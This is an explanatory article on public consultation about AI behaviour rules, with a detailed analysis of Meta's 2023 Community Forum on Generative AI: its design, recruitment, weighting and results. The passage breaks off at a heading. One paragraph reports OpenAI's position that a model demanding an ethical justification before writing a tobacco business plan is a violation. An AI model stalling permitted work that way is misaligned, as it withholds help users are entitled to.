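# Public Consultation on AI Principles, Including Meta's Community Forum on Generative AI

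## What does it mean to consult the public on how AI should behave?

Public consultation on AI principles means asking people outside an AI developer how its systems should behave, so that their answers (public input) can inform the rules for those systems. Companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have run such consultations since 2022, as have universities, non-profit groups and governments.

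### How a language model comes to have rules

Most of these exercises concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing, and it writes a reply by making these predictions one after another. It also picks up ways of speaking, reasoning and making choices from that writing, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). In a further step called fine-tuning, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, or rewards it for the better of two answers, until the model usually responds in the preferred way. Someone has to decide which answers are better, and that decision has to be written down so that it can be applied across millions of conversations.

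One such document is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave and which the company trains them to follow. Anthropic has a constitution, a written list of principles used to train or guide a language model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its content directly shapes the behaviour of Claude, Anthropic's model. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that this happens partly because Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic data (practice material that a model writes) and to rank candidate responses.

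A written rule is a target that an AI model may not meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's released models do not fully match the Model Spec, because training lags behind revisions, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and can never cover every situation. People who get the wording changed therefore change what the developer aims for, but not necessarily how its models behave.

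It makes sense to ask the public about rules that depend on ethical judgment, because these rules are still needed as models improve. Some other rules are engineering fixes. According to an OpenAI post, the company once told its models to show their working before answering hard calculations, and newer models learned to do that without the instruction. But OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot tell a model which ethical trade-offs to make. The same post says that a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company if a user asks, and counts it as a violation if the model first demands an ethical justification. Someone who thinks tobacco firms should not exist might reasonably want the opposite. People also disagree about whether a chatbot may act as a user's romantic partner. One person sees comfort for a lonely adult where another sees a company profiting from loneliness, and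 testing the model cannot settle the disagreement.

### Polls, product feedback and paid raters

Consulting the public on how AI should behave means asking people questions whose answers could become rules for a system, such as whether it should remember a user's habits by default. Opinion polls on AI usually measure general attitudes. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, notes that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, with little agreement on how, or on whom to trust with it. A developer cannot turn that into a rule for a chatbot. Many organisers also give participants material to read first. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, contrasted this with ordinary user surveys, in which people report impressions of a subject they may not know.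 The contrast does not always hold, since OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that was itself a survey, with no discussion among participants.

Product feedback comes from people who use a product and choose to report a fault. People who avoid chatbots send none, even when a chatbot affects them, for example because their employer or school has adopted one. But feedback has its own democratic value. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends partly on people's ability to respond to what an authority is already doing, and that the operators of an AI system cannot fully understand its behaviour without hearing from people who have dealt with it. A one-off consultation before release cannot collect responses to a system already in use.

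Paid raters are the hardest to tell apart from participants because their work can look identical. The Collective Intelligence Project is a non-profit that builds public input into AI. *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, describes a programme in India called Samiksha. Workers in the programme earn money by writing and judging test queries, more than 25,000 in 11 languages, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and clarity. A rater typically judges how well an answer meets a standard, whereas public input concerns what the standard should be. OpenAI's participants also ranked four model answers to each prompt, but they did so by personal preference, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria.

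### Deliberation and mini-publics

Deliberation is discussion in which people learn about an issue, hear arguments on several sides and then state a view. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory behind it, under which a collective decision is legitimate when it grows out of an exchange of reasons. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas hoped that in such an exchange the better argument would prevail over coercion and bargaining power. The paper also cites the long-standing criticism that real discussions reproduce the inequalities of the society around them, so that some speakers have more influence whatever they say.

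A whole population cannot deliberate together, so organisers convene a mini-public, a small group chosen to resemble the larger population, to deliberate instead. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports on one that the European Commission convened. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months to discuss the health of democracy, with AI as one topic among several. Such a panel is meant to show roughly what the wider public would think if it had the time and the material. How well it does so depends on how closely the group resembles the public and how fair the material is.

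An exercise can involve deliberation without a mini-public, or involve neither. Anthropic's 2026 conversations with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups involve a lot of discussion, but the participants weren't chosen to mirror a population. OpenAI's 2025 survey drew on a varied pool of people in 19 countries, who worked through the prompts without debating them.

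### Why ask the public, and why not

Organisers tend to start by arguing that consultation makes AI rules more legitimate, because a few companies write them for a very large number of people who had no part in choosing them. OpenAI says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, adds that consultation can rebuild trust. He points to Taiwan, where the former digital minister Audrey Tang reports that trust rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 after the government combined new digital tools with changes in values and communication. This is weak evidence for AI companies, because Taiwan's governing party also changed in those years and users cannot remove a firm's management as voters can remove a government.

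Consultation can also supply knowledge that developers lack. Arnstein (1969) gives an example from urban planning in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Well-meaning planners in Denver, working on a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, saw residents paying high prices at local shops and concluded that they needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers overcharged but also gave credit, offered advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare or salary cheque. Planners and residents then agreed to create credit institutions instead.

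Fairness is a separate reason to consult the public, and it would hold even if developers learned nothing new. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, Stanford's centre for research on democracy, argues that people affected by a policy should have the right to speak about its contents and to understand why it was adopted. It also warns that firms competing for profit may overlook what ordinary people see as ethical problems.

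The main argument against consulting the public is that people may lack the information to decide technical trade-offs. Even advocates accept part of this. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) quotes Divya Siddarth, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, as saying that one cannot go to people and ask what evaluations they would design for models. After being taught about AI in Meta's October 2024 forum, participants knew more facts but still found the technical side hard, including why models produce false statements. Some relevant information is also private, and Anthis and colleagues point out that companies and governments cannot readily share it.

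OpenAI found a related difficulty in its own survey. Participants compared answers to a single prompt without weighing one principle against another, so a person could favour allowing erotica without thinking about children's safety. They also could not see risks that appear only at scale, such as mass political manipulation made possible by a permissive rule.

Another worry is that participants have less at stake than the developer, since they give up only a few hours and the developer is responsible for the result. The Model Spec, for example, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. This argument seems weaker than the one about information, because members of the public also live with the systems, and a company's interest in its own reputation differs from an interest in getting the answer right.

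Rose replies to the objection by having the public set values and priorities while experts work out the implementation. This is sensible for many questions, but it is harder to do when values and implementation depend on each other. For example, deciding how many harmless requests a model may refuse in order to block one dangerous one requires both a technical judgment about how well the model can recognize a user's intent and a value judgment about how much each kind of error matters. Whoever translates the public's values into a rule keeps a good deal of discretion.

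Anthis and colleagues tried another approach, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. Most of the 746 people in their experiment still preferred to take part themselves.

### Arnstein's ladder

How much a consultation is worth also depends on what happens to the answers. Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation in the US housing department, found officials and residents using the word "participation" for very different things. She ranked eight practices by how much power citizens hold over the outcome:

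| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use advisory committees to win support | Non-participation |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat citizens' attitudes as the problem to cure | Non-participation |
| 3. Informing | Facts flow one way, from officials to citizens | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | Tokenism |
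| 5. Placation | Citizens advise; officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens negotiate with those in power | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the decision-making seats | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens manage the programme | Citizen power |

Arnstein called consultation a legitimate step that becomes a sham when nothing else accompanies it. Her example is a series of surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most had answered without knowing what else was possible, and she suspected they would have ranked playgrounds lower if anyone had mentioned free prepaid health insurance.

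She expected "big business" to face the same demands next, and her scale fits the AI exercises reasonably well, with most of them at consultation or placation. OpenAI reviewed the proposals from its survey internally, then adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. It says it is less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. The European Commission says its panel's proposals will inform its work, which commits it to little. *The urban right to AI* (2026) observes that organisations can take up community input selectively while keeping control of the agenda. Such practices lead to accusations of participation-washing, which means consulting the public for appearance and leaving decisions as they were.

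Arnstein's ladder measures only power. A careful mini-public whose advice a company may ignore ranks below a badly informed committee with a majority of the votes. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and said that real programmes might need 150 rungs. If the objection about technical knowledge is at all valid, some decisions also don't belong on the top rung.

### The main exercises, 2022 to 2026

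Meta keeps a public list of its Community Forums, the first two of which covered climate misinformation and harassment in virtual reality. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers the 2023 forum, which used Deliberative Polling, a method of surveying people before and after they discuss an issue. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* describes a later forum on devices such as AI glasses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's exercise, which used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's short statements. Rose also names local efforts in the United States, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. A dash marks a figure missing from the source.

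| Organiser | Date | People | Countries | Method and question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2022 | 257 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, US | Pilot forum: what to do about misleading climate content | Meta |
| Meta, Stanford | December 2022 | – | – | Forum: bullying and harassment in the metaverse | Clegg |
| Collective Intelligence Project, OpenAI | June 2023 | – | US | Online survey open to participants' own ideas: which AI risks matter most | Andresen |
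| Meta, Stanford | October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | Deliberative Polling: how AI chatbots should interact with people | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab |
| Anthropic, Collective Intelligence Project | Published 2024 | About 1,000 | US | Polis: which principles a model should follow | Huang and colleagues |
| Meta, Stanford | October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | Deliberative Polling: how AI agents should personalise and interact | Meta |
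| Collective Intelligence Project | 2025 | Over 10,000 | More than 70 | Six online dialogues: hopes, fears and priorities for AI | Collective Intelligence Project |
| OpenAI | Published August 2025 | About 1,000 | 19 | Ranking of model answers: how models should behave in contested cases | OpenAI |
| Several companies, Stanford | November 2025 | 503 | India, US | Forum: how people should use AI agents, and where they see value | Meta |
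| Meta, Stanford | November 2025 | 550 | India, US | Deliberative Polling: privacy, and who sets the rules for AI wearables | Meta |
| Anthropic | Announced May 2026 | More than 15 groups | – | Dialogues with religious and cross-cultural groups: what it means for an AI to be good | Anthropic |
| European Commission | 2026 | About 150 | 27 EU states | Citizens' panel: democratic resilience, including AI | The Brussels Times |

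## How was Meta's 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI run?

Meta's October 2023 forum asked 1,545 people in four countries to judge 38 proposals about AI chatbots, before and after a weekend of online discussion. Much of its design came from the two forums Meta held the year before.

### The earlier forums

Meta began with a small climate pilot, in which three groups of Facebook users met from February to April 2022, according to Computing's *Facebook experimenting with user participation in its moderation rules*. Meta explains in *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation* that the pilot's question concerned posts that may mislead people but contain no false claim for fact-checkers to debunk.

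The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British policy consultancy, ran the groups as online citizens' assemblies, whose members work towards a joint recommendation. BIT wanted to know whether people could master a hard subject in limited time, whether discussion would divide them further, and whether the format would work online and across languages. In its own evaluation, BIT found that a clear majority of participants wanted Meta to use similar processes for other decisions, as long as Meta acted on the recommendations.

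In *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums*, Harris, Meta's vice-president for governance, announced a much larger forum for December 2022 and said its recommendations would not bind the company. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that more than 6,300 people from 32 countries considered 56 proposals about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. By the end, 63 per cent wanted platform owners to make private spaces with repeated bullying less visible, but only 43 per cent wanted those spaces removed. A control group of similar size answered the same surveys without deliberating. Meta and its partners kept the method, software and division of work for the 2023 forum.

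### Deliberative Polling

The forum used Deliberative Polling. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed this method to find out what a population would think if its members could consider an issue under good conditions.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes those conditions. The organisers survey a sample, drawn as randomly as possible, and give everyone balanced briefing material. Participants then talk in small groups, with a moderator who offers no opinions, and put questions to experts. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they do not have to agree, and the result is their individual survey answers before and after deliberating.

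Fishkin's centre organised more than 50 of these polls in person between 1990 and 2017, on subjects such as energy policy in Texas and constitutional change in Mongolia. A typical poll brought 200 to 300 people together for several days, which meant paying for travel, a venue and trained facilitators. Holding the event online removes most of that cost. Gelauff and colleagues, who built Stanford's online platform, acknowledge that it also removes the shared meals and coffee breaks where participants get to know one another. They add that people may be less likely to turn up when an invitation is so easy to accept.

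### Who did what

Meta sponsored the 2023 forum and chose the four countries. Democracy Technologies, an outlet Meta invited to observe the event, reports that Meta's generative AI and governance teams settled the topics with the Stanford team. Stanford's lab and another Stanford group supplied the discussion platform, and the lab published the results. The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants.

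The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) wrote the educational materials and analysed a sample of the discussions, but the partners describe the rest of its role differently. BIT writes that it "designed and delivered" the forum, whereas Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab says it directed the design itself, in collaboration with BIT and Meta. Democracy Technologies reports that Stanford administered the forum. An outsider therefore can't easily tell who was responsible for a particular choice, such as the wording of an argument.

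An advisory committee vetted the forum's briefing materials. It also provided many of the experts who answered participants' questions, so anything the committee overlooked could be missing from both the materials and the answers.

### The weekend of 28–29 October

Participants took the first survey before seeing any briefing material. They then received an information pack of about 50 pages, which explained how chatbots work and why Meta was holding the forum. The proposals came with background and arguments for and against. One proposal would let people use a chatbot however they like, including for a romantic relationship, as long as they are informed. Stanford counts 38 proposals on the agenda, though its results tables list 36.

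The first day dealt with how chatbots should offer guidance and advice, and the second with how they should interact with people and help them interact with others. Each country's participants deliberated separately, in their own language. Each day's session lasted about three hours, starting in small groups and ending with a plenary where a panel of six experts took questions the groups had voted for. Participants completed the final survey after the last plenary.

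It is less clear how much of this a typical participant attended. Gelauff and colleagues list 3.8 hours of scheduled small-group time per person, but report that 1,602 people spent a combined 3,243 hours in the rooms, or about two hours each. (Their headcount is higher than Stanford's 1,545 because it covers everyone assigned to a room, including people who did not complete both surveys.) People were present for an average of only a little over half of the planned discussion, so the results combine those who followed the whole programme with others who missed a good part.

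### How the automated moderator worked

Software ran the small groups without a human moderator. It randomly assigned people to groups of about 8 to 12 as they arrived. Each topic opened with a recorded prompt, and the relevant arguments stayed on screen while the group talked.

Anyone who wanted to speak clicked a button to join a queue that the whole group could see. By default, the platform gives each speaker 45 seconds, then opens the next person's microphone. The previous speaker may rejoin the end of the queue. A participant with an urgent issue, such as a sound problem, can interrupt for 15 seconds.

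The platform also prompts people who stay silent. Everyone in the room sees a prompt after 20 seconds of silence, and anyone who has said nothing for about three minutes gets a private one. Some prompts contain a question about an argument from the agenda that the group has barely discussed. The platform can thus steer a group towards a neglected argument without a moderator raising it, but it uses only arguments that the organisers approved in advance.

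Any group member can call a private vote on moving to the next topic. The vote passes if at least two people, and more than half of those who respond, are in favour. Otherwise, the platform moves the group on when it runs 20 per cent over its time for a topic, with no overrun allowed on the last topic.

The platform "intervened if there was incivility", according to Stanford's summary, though people make most of that decision. The software transcribes speech live and scores it for toxicity, or how likely it is to be abusive. When a remark passes a threshold, or a participant reports someone for abuse, the other members of the room vote on whether there is a problem. The result goes to human supervisors, who watch many rooms at once and can silence a person or block them from the platform.

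In the last 15 minutes of a discussion, the group chooses its questions for the experts. Each member may submit one question, and the members then rank them. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each member ranks it. The group edits the leading questions and ranks them twice more to pick two.

The automated moderator does not correct false statements, because Stanford's guidelines forbid human moderators from doing so. Meta assigns corrections to the expert panel, which can only address errors that come up in the plenary session.

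Democracy Technologies observed a few rooms and saw some of the weaknesses of this arrangement. Many speakers did not realise they could end their turn early, so the group sat in silence until the timer ran out. Some people kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated nudges. Still, the observer heard enough serious discussion to expect that such platforms would last.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that the lack of a human moderator matters little. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish study that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform without one. On average, opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. However, the study was still under review and provides little evidence on whether quiet people get a fair hearing.

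### Recruitment

Fishkin's method calls for a random sample, but YouGov draws on opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. It interviewed 16,344 of them and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. Stanford reports what happened next:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
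| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Turnout among the invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Assigned to control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Completed as controls | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

The organisers had aimed for 200 participants per country and got nearly twice as many. Of the people interviewed, 9.4 per cent took part. People were slightly more willing than this suggests, because the organisers kept 1,502 interested people out of the event to serve as controls. If they had invited everyone who was interested and the turnout rate had stayed the same, about 13 per cent would have taken part.

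Most of the loss came from people's own choices. Two in three of those interviewed did not express interest, and six in ten of those invited did not become participants. Meta offers help with technology, internet access and childcare to make its forums easier to attend, but organisers cannot make uninterested people take part in a weekend of discussion.

### How weighting works

A sample can have too many people from some groups and too few from others. Weighting corrects for this by counting some answers more heavily than others. YouGov used raking, which adjusts the weights so that the sample matches the population on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them.

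A sample of 100 people might include 60 graduates and 40 people under 45, when the population is 30 per cent graduates and 50 per cent under 45. Raking first halves the weight of each graduate and multiplies that of each non-graduate by 1.75. The weighted sample then matches the population on education, but only 45 per cent of it is under 45, so the next step raises the weight of younger people and lowers that of older people.

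| Group | In the sample | After adjusting education | After adjusting age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates under 45 | 20 | 10 | 11.1 |
| Graduates 45 and over | 40 | 20 | 18.2 |
| Non-graduates under 45 | 20 | 35 | 38.9 |
| Non-graduates 45 and over | 20 | 35 | 31.8 |

The age groups now match the population, but the share of graduates has fallen to 29.3 per cent, so the procedure adjusts for education again, this time by less. After a few more rounds, both age and education match the population. At this stage each young non-graduate already counts as almost two people, and each older graduate as less than half of one.

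YouGov weighted the forum's participants and controls separately in each country, using combinations of age and gender, and education overall. For the United States it also used race, with targets from a large 2019 census survey.

### Were the participants "highly representative"?

Stanford describes the participants as "highly representative" and concludes that the results apply to the general population of each country. The demographic evidence for this is mixed. Men and women took part in nearly equal numbers in every country, but before weighting, 68 per cent of the American participants had at least some tertiary education. A later table, apparently weighted, gives a figure of 62 per cent, so the educational imbalance in the United States seems to have been modest.

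Germany is harder to judge. About 52 per cent of its participants were over 54 before weighting, and the later table still puts them at 51 per cent. Stanford gives no census figures for comparison, so a reader cannot tell whether Germany's adult population is that old or the weighting left older people overrepresented. About 65 per cent of the German participants held the Abitur, the school certificate that leads to university. The later table combines it with two lower certificates in one category covering 98 per cent of participants, which would hide any imbalance among the three.

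In Brazil, people with primary education or less made up 7.7 per cent of the participants, or 26 individuals, but 21.7 per cent in the later table. If that table is weighted, each of them counted as nearly three people, and a few unusual opinions among the 26 could noticeably shift the national result. The same group made up only 13.2 per cent of the Brazilian controls. The two shares would be the same if YouGov had fully matched both participants and controls to the same population.

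A more serious problem is that even perfect demographic weights cannot reveal what people who stayed at home would have said. Weighting can give more influence to the non-graduates who came, for example, but this works only if attendees and non-attendees are alike within each category of age, gender and education. People who volunteer for a weekend on AI may well be different from those who don't.

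One likely difference between participants and the general population is experience with chatbots. About 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, and YouGov's weights did not adjust for this. In the United States, support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships, was 20 to 30 percentage points higher among chatbot users than among non-users. If the forum had a larger share of users than the population, its American results would overstate public support on that question.

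To check what it calls attitudinal representativeness, Stanford compared the participants' first-survey answers with the control group's. But the controls also came from the third of interviewees who wanted to take part, so the check can only show whether two groups of interested people resembled each other. Comparing participants with the 10,868 people who did not express interest would be a better test, provided that those people answered the same questions in the first survey.

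The check still found statistically significant differences between German participants and controls on 13 of the 36 proposals. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about two. Brazil had three, Spain two and the United States one. On informed users' freedom to have romantic relationships with chatbots, German participants averaged 3.77 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), and German controls averaged 4.83. The German participants were also warier than the controls of chatbots that use people's online activity.

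Stanford calls these gaps small and notes that both groups were usually on the same side of an issue. But the gap on romantic use, about 1.1 points, is sizeable by the forum's own standard, since the largest effect the lab attributes to deliberation in any of the four countries was 1.15 points. The claim of high representativeness seems defensible for gender and roughly so for age, but the published evidence does not establish it for opinions.

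### What the control group can show

People may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the forum, such as a news story or having answered the same questions before. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the control groups in Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums tended to converge between the two surveys, although they had no briefing or discussion. Without control groups, Stanford might have attributed that convergence to deliberation.

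Stanford therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among controls from the change among participants. On the German question about romantic use, participants' score rose from 3.77 to 4.31 while controls' score fell from 4.83 to 4.76. The estimated effect is 0.53 minus −0.07, or 0.60 points. The subtraction removes the difference in starting points, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum.

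Random assignment would make this assumption much safer. Stanford's analysis says only that YouGov's interested respondents "were assigned" to one group or the other. Goyal and colleagues state that assignment was random, and they are probably right. Two of them, Gelauff and Goel, also contributed to the Stanford analysis, so they had good reason to know. However, their sentence covers several events at once and does not describe how assignment was done.

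Random assignment at the invitation stage allows a fair comparison between everyone invited and everyone held back, but Stanford compared the 39 per cent of invited people who took part with the 74 per cent of controls who finished. The control group should include many people who would have skipped the weekend if invited, while the participant group excludes them. This could explain the German gaps, since the Germans who gave up a weekend may have been more cautious about chatbots from the start. If people who chose to attend also react differently to news, or think harder after a first survey, some of the measured effect comes from those differences rather than from the forum.

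Researchers often deal with this by comparing everyone they invited, including those who never came, with the whole control group. The organisers could not do so because they sent the second survey only to controls and attendees. Gelauff and colleagues describe another solution, used in a Norwegian experiment where both groups deliberated but on different topics. Each group served as the control for the other's topic, so both consisted of people willing to attend.

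## What did the 2023 participants conclude, and how far did discussion change their minds?

By the end of the October 2023 weekend, most participants were willing to let chatbots remember past conversations and sound human, as long as users know about it. In every country, more than seven in ten also wanted chatbots to stay out of romance. People held most of these views before the discussion started. The clearest change was that support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in all four countries.

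### The main results

Participants rated their support for most proposals on a scale of 0 to 10, or answered "don't know". The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published average ratings for each country and, for most proposals, the percentage of people in favour. The table gives that percentage before and after the event.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
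| Use them if the user knows | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
| Use them if the user knows and can see and delete the history | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Use other data, such as online activity, to personalise | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |
| Use such data with the user's permission | 84 → 83 | 59 → 58 | 72 → 80 | 68 → 71 |
| Be as human-like as possible without telling the user | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
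| Be as human-like as possible if the user knows | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Allow any use, including romance, if the user is aware | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Allow any legal use, whether or not the user is aware | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66 → 73 | 61 → 66 | 68 → 66 | 63 → 67 |
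| Let an assistant give answers that may offend | 45 → 37 | 33 → 33 | 38 → 41 | 42 → 38 |
| Let an entertaining character give answers that may offend | 52 → 46 | 38 → 45 | 43 → 49 | 45 → 53 |

These shares can rise simply because undecided people make up their minds. For example, American support for keeping an entertaining chatbot within its role rose by 15.6 percentage points, while the share answering "don't know" fell by 10.6 points and opposition fell by only 2.7. So the average rating is a better guide to whether people with an opinion changed it.

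Before the discussion, more participants in Spain and the United States favoured than opposed letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user. Afterwards, opponents led by 47 to 38 per cent in Spain and by 52 to 34 per cent in the United States. Support more than doubled in every country if the user was told, and rose further if the user could also see and delete the history. Germans stayed much warier than participants elsewhere of chatbots that draw on a person's online activity, even with permission.

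Participants disagreed about whether chatbots should be human-like at all, with support ranging from 40 per cent in Germany to 54 per cent in Spain. They agreed much more about disclosure. Between 64 and 79 per cent opposed making a chatbot as human-like as possible without telling the user, but a majority in each country accepted it if the user knows. They took a similar view of people using a chatbot for help with their relationships. Between 52 and 62 per cent would allow this if the other person knows about it, but only 18 to 29 per cent would if the other person doesn't.

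After the discussions, most participants in each country preferred either periodic reminders that they were talking to a chatbot or a single notice at registration. Before the event, the most popular choice among Americans was for the chatbot to identify itself in every reply, but support for this fell from 34 to 19 per cent. No more than 5 per cent in any country thought a notice unnecessary.

Answers about romance depended heavily on the wording. In Brazil, 64 per cent would let people use chatbots in any legal way they like, whether or not they are aware of how the chatbot works. Only 38 per cent supported a proposal that required awareness and mentioned romantic relationships. The first proposal permits almost everything the second does, with fewer conditions, so consistent respondents who wanted safeguards should have liked it less. The word "romantic" seems to have changed what many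 people thought they were voting on. A company could cite either figure as the public's view of user freedom.

The Behavioural Insights Team sampled the discussions and reported that participants in Spain and Brazil strongly opposed relationships between people and chatbots. In the surveys, however, support for allowing romance with informed users was 37 or 38 per cent in every country by the end, and opposition was highest in Germany. The people who spoke about romance in the sampled groups may have been more opposed to it than those who stayed quiet.

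Large majorities of participants wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default, and fewer than half in each country would let an assistant give answers that some people find offensive. More would allow such answers from a chatbot playing an entertaining character, but this group was a majority only among the Americans. About 70 to 75 per cent of participants wanted users to control how predictable a chatbot is.

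### Sources, perspectives and national differences

Participants trusted expert sources more than national ones. Between 65 and 84 per cent approved of relying on globally recognised authorities such as the World Health Organization, and the range was the same for peer-reviewed science and major press outlets. Support for relying on organisations from the user's own country ranged from 51 per cent in Germany to 69 per cent in Brazil.

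Participants also considered whose perspective a chatbot should give when it explains the trade-offs of an issue. Only 30 per cent of German participants supported using the views of the user's national organisations regardless of their human rights records, but 70 per cent supported it if the chatbot left out views that conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups. In Brazil, the same condition raised support from 44 to 61 per cent. Participants in all four countries thus cared more about human rights than about whether a view was local or international. The Behavioural Insights Team found that people still struggled to agree on what counts as a "widely accepted" standard.

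The same team calls Brazil an outlier because its participants stressed local perspectives. The survey results partly confirm this, as support for international perspectives that conflict with local ones fell in Brazil but rose in Spain. However, 77 per cent of Brazilian participants still favoured global authorities as sources, and 77 per cent supported a proposal that chatbots present trade-offs "from the country in which they were created". Taken literally, the proposal would mean that an American chatbot gave Brazilians an American view. Some participants may have thought "they" referred to the trade-offs, so this result is hard to interpret.

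Differences within a country were sometimes larger than those between countries. Before the discussion, support for romantic use, unrestricted legal use and AI help with human relationships was about 20 to 40 points higher among Americans under 45 than among older Americans. Support for romantic use was about 20 points higher among American men than among women, and the discussion did not close that gap. A developer that followed the national average would set a rule that one generation found much too strict and another found too loose.

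*Navigating the Future of AI*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement of the results, reports that people who had used AI and those who had not came closer to agreement. The full results show the same general tendency, with exceptions. In Brazil, for instance, the two groups moved further apart on whether chatbots should be allowed to give offensive answers to informed users, because people who had not used chatbots became more opposed.

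### Two worked cases of difference-in-differences

The before-and-after figures include changes that would have happened without the forum. Difference-in-differences removes these by subtracting the change in the control group. The table applies this method to the average ratings of four proposals. Because of rounding, the changes listed can differ by 0.01 from those calculated from the ratings shown.

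| Country and proposal | Participants | Control group | Effect | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: use past conversations without telling the user | 5.08 → 4.02 (−1.06) | 5.75 → 5.85 (+0.09) | −1.15 | Yes |
| Germany: be as human-like as possible without telling the user | 2.76 → 2.07 (−0.69) | 3.53 → 3.02 (−0.50) | −0.19 | No |
| Germany: take information mainly from national organisations | 5.32 → 5.80 (+0.48) | 6.02 → 5.49 (−0.53) | +1.01 | Yes |
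| Germany: use AI help in a relationship without the other person knowing | 3.16 → 3.04 (−0.12) | 3.88 → 3.31 (−0.57) | +0.45 | Yes |

In Brazil, the participants' rating fell by 1.06 points, while the control group's rose by only 0.09. The difference, −1.15 points, is the largest effect in any country.

Support for undisclosed human-likeness also fell among German participants, by 0.69 points, but it fell by 0.50 points among Germans who had no briefing or discussion. That leaves an effect of −0.19 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Either something outside the forum made Germans more cautious, or answering the same question twice did. German participants also started at 2.76 on a scale whose lowest point is zero, so their support had less room to fall than the Brazilians' did.

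The last two rows show how the method can mislead. About half of the largest German effect comes from a fall in the control group. Participants became slightly less supportive of hidden AI help in relationships, but the calculated effect is positive because the control group's support fell further. This figure is therefore not evidence that discussion made Germans like the idea.

Regression to the mean probably contributed to these results. When two groups differ partly by luck in a first survey, they tend to move closer in the second, and difference-in-differences counts that movement as an effect. Five of the eight significant German effects are on the 13 proposals where participants and controls already differed at the start, and all five are in the direction that closes that gap. Regression to the mean is less likely to explain the Brazilian result on past conversations, because participants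 already rated the proposal lower than the controls did and then moved further away from them.

### How many of the effects could be chance?

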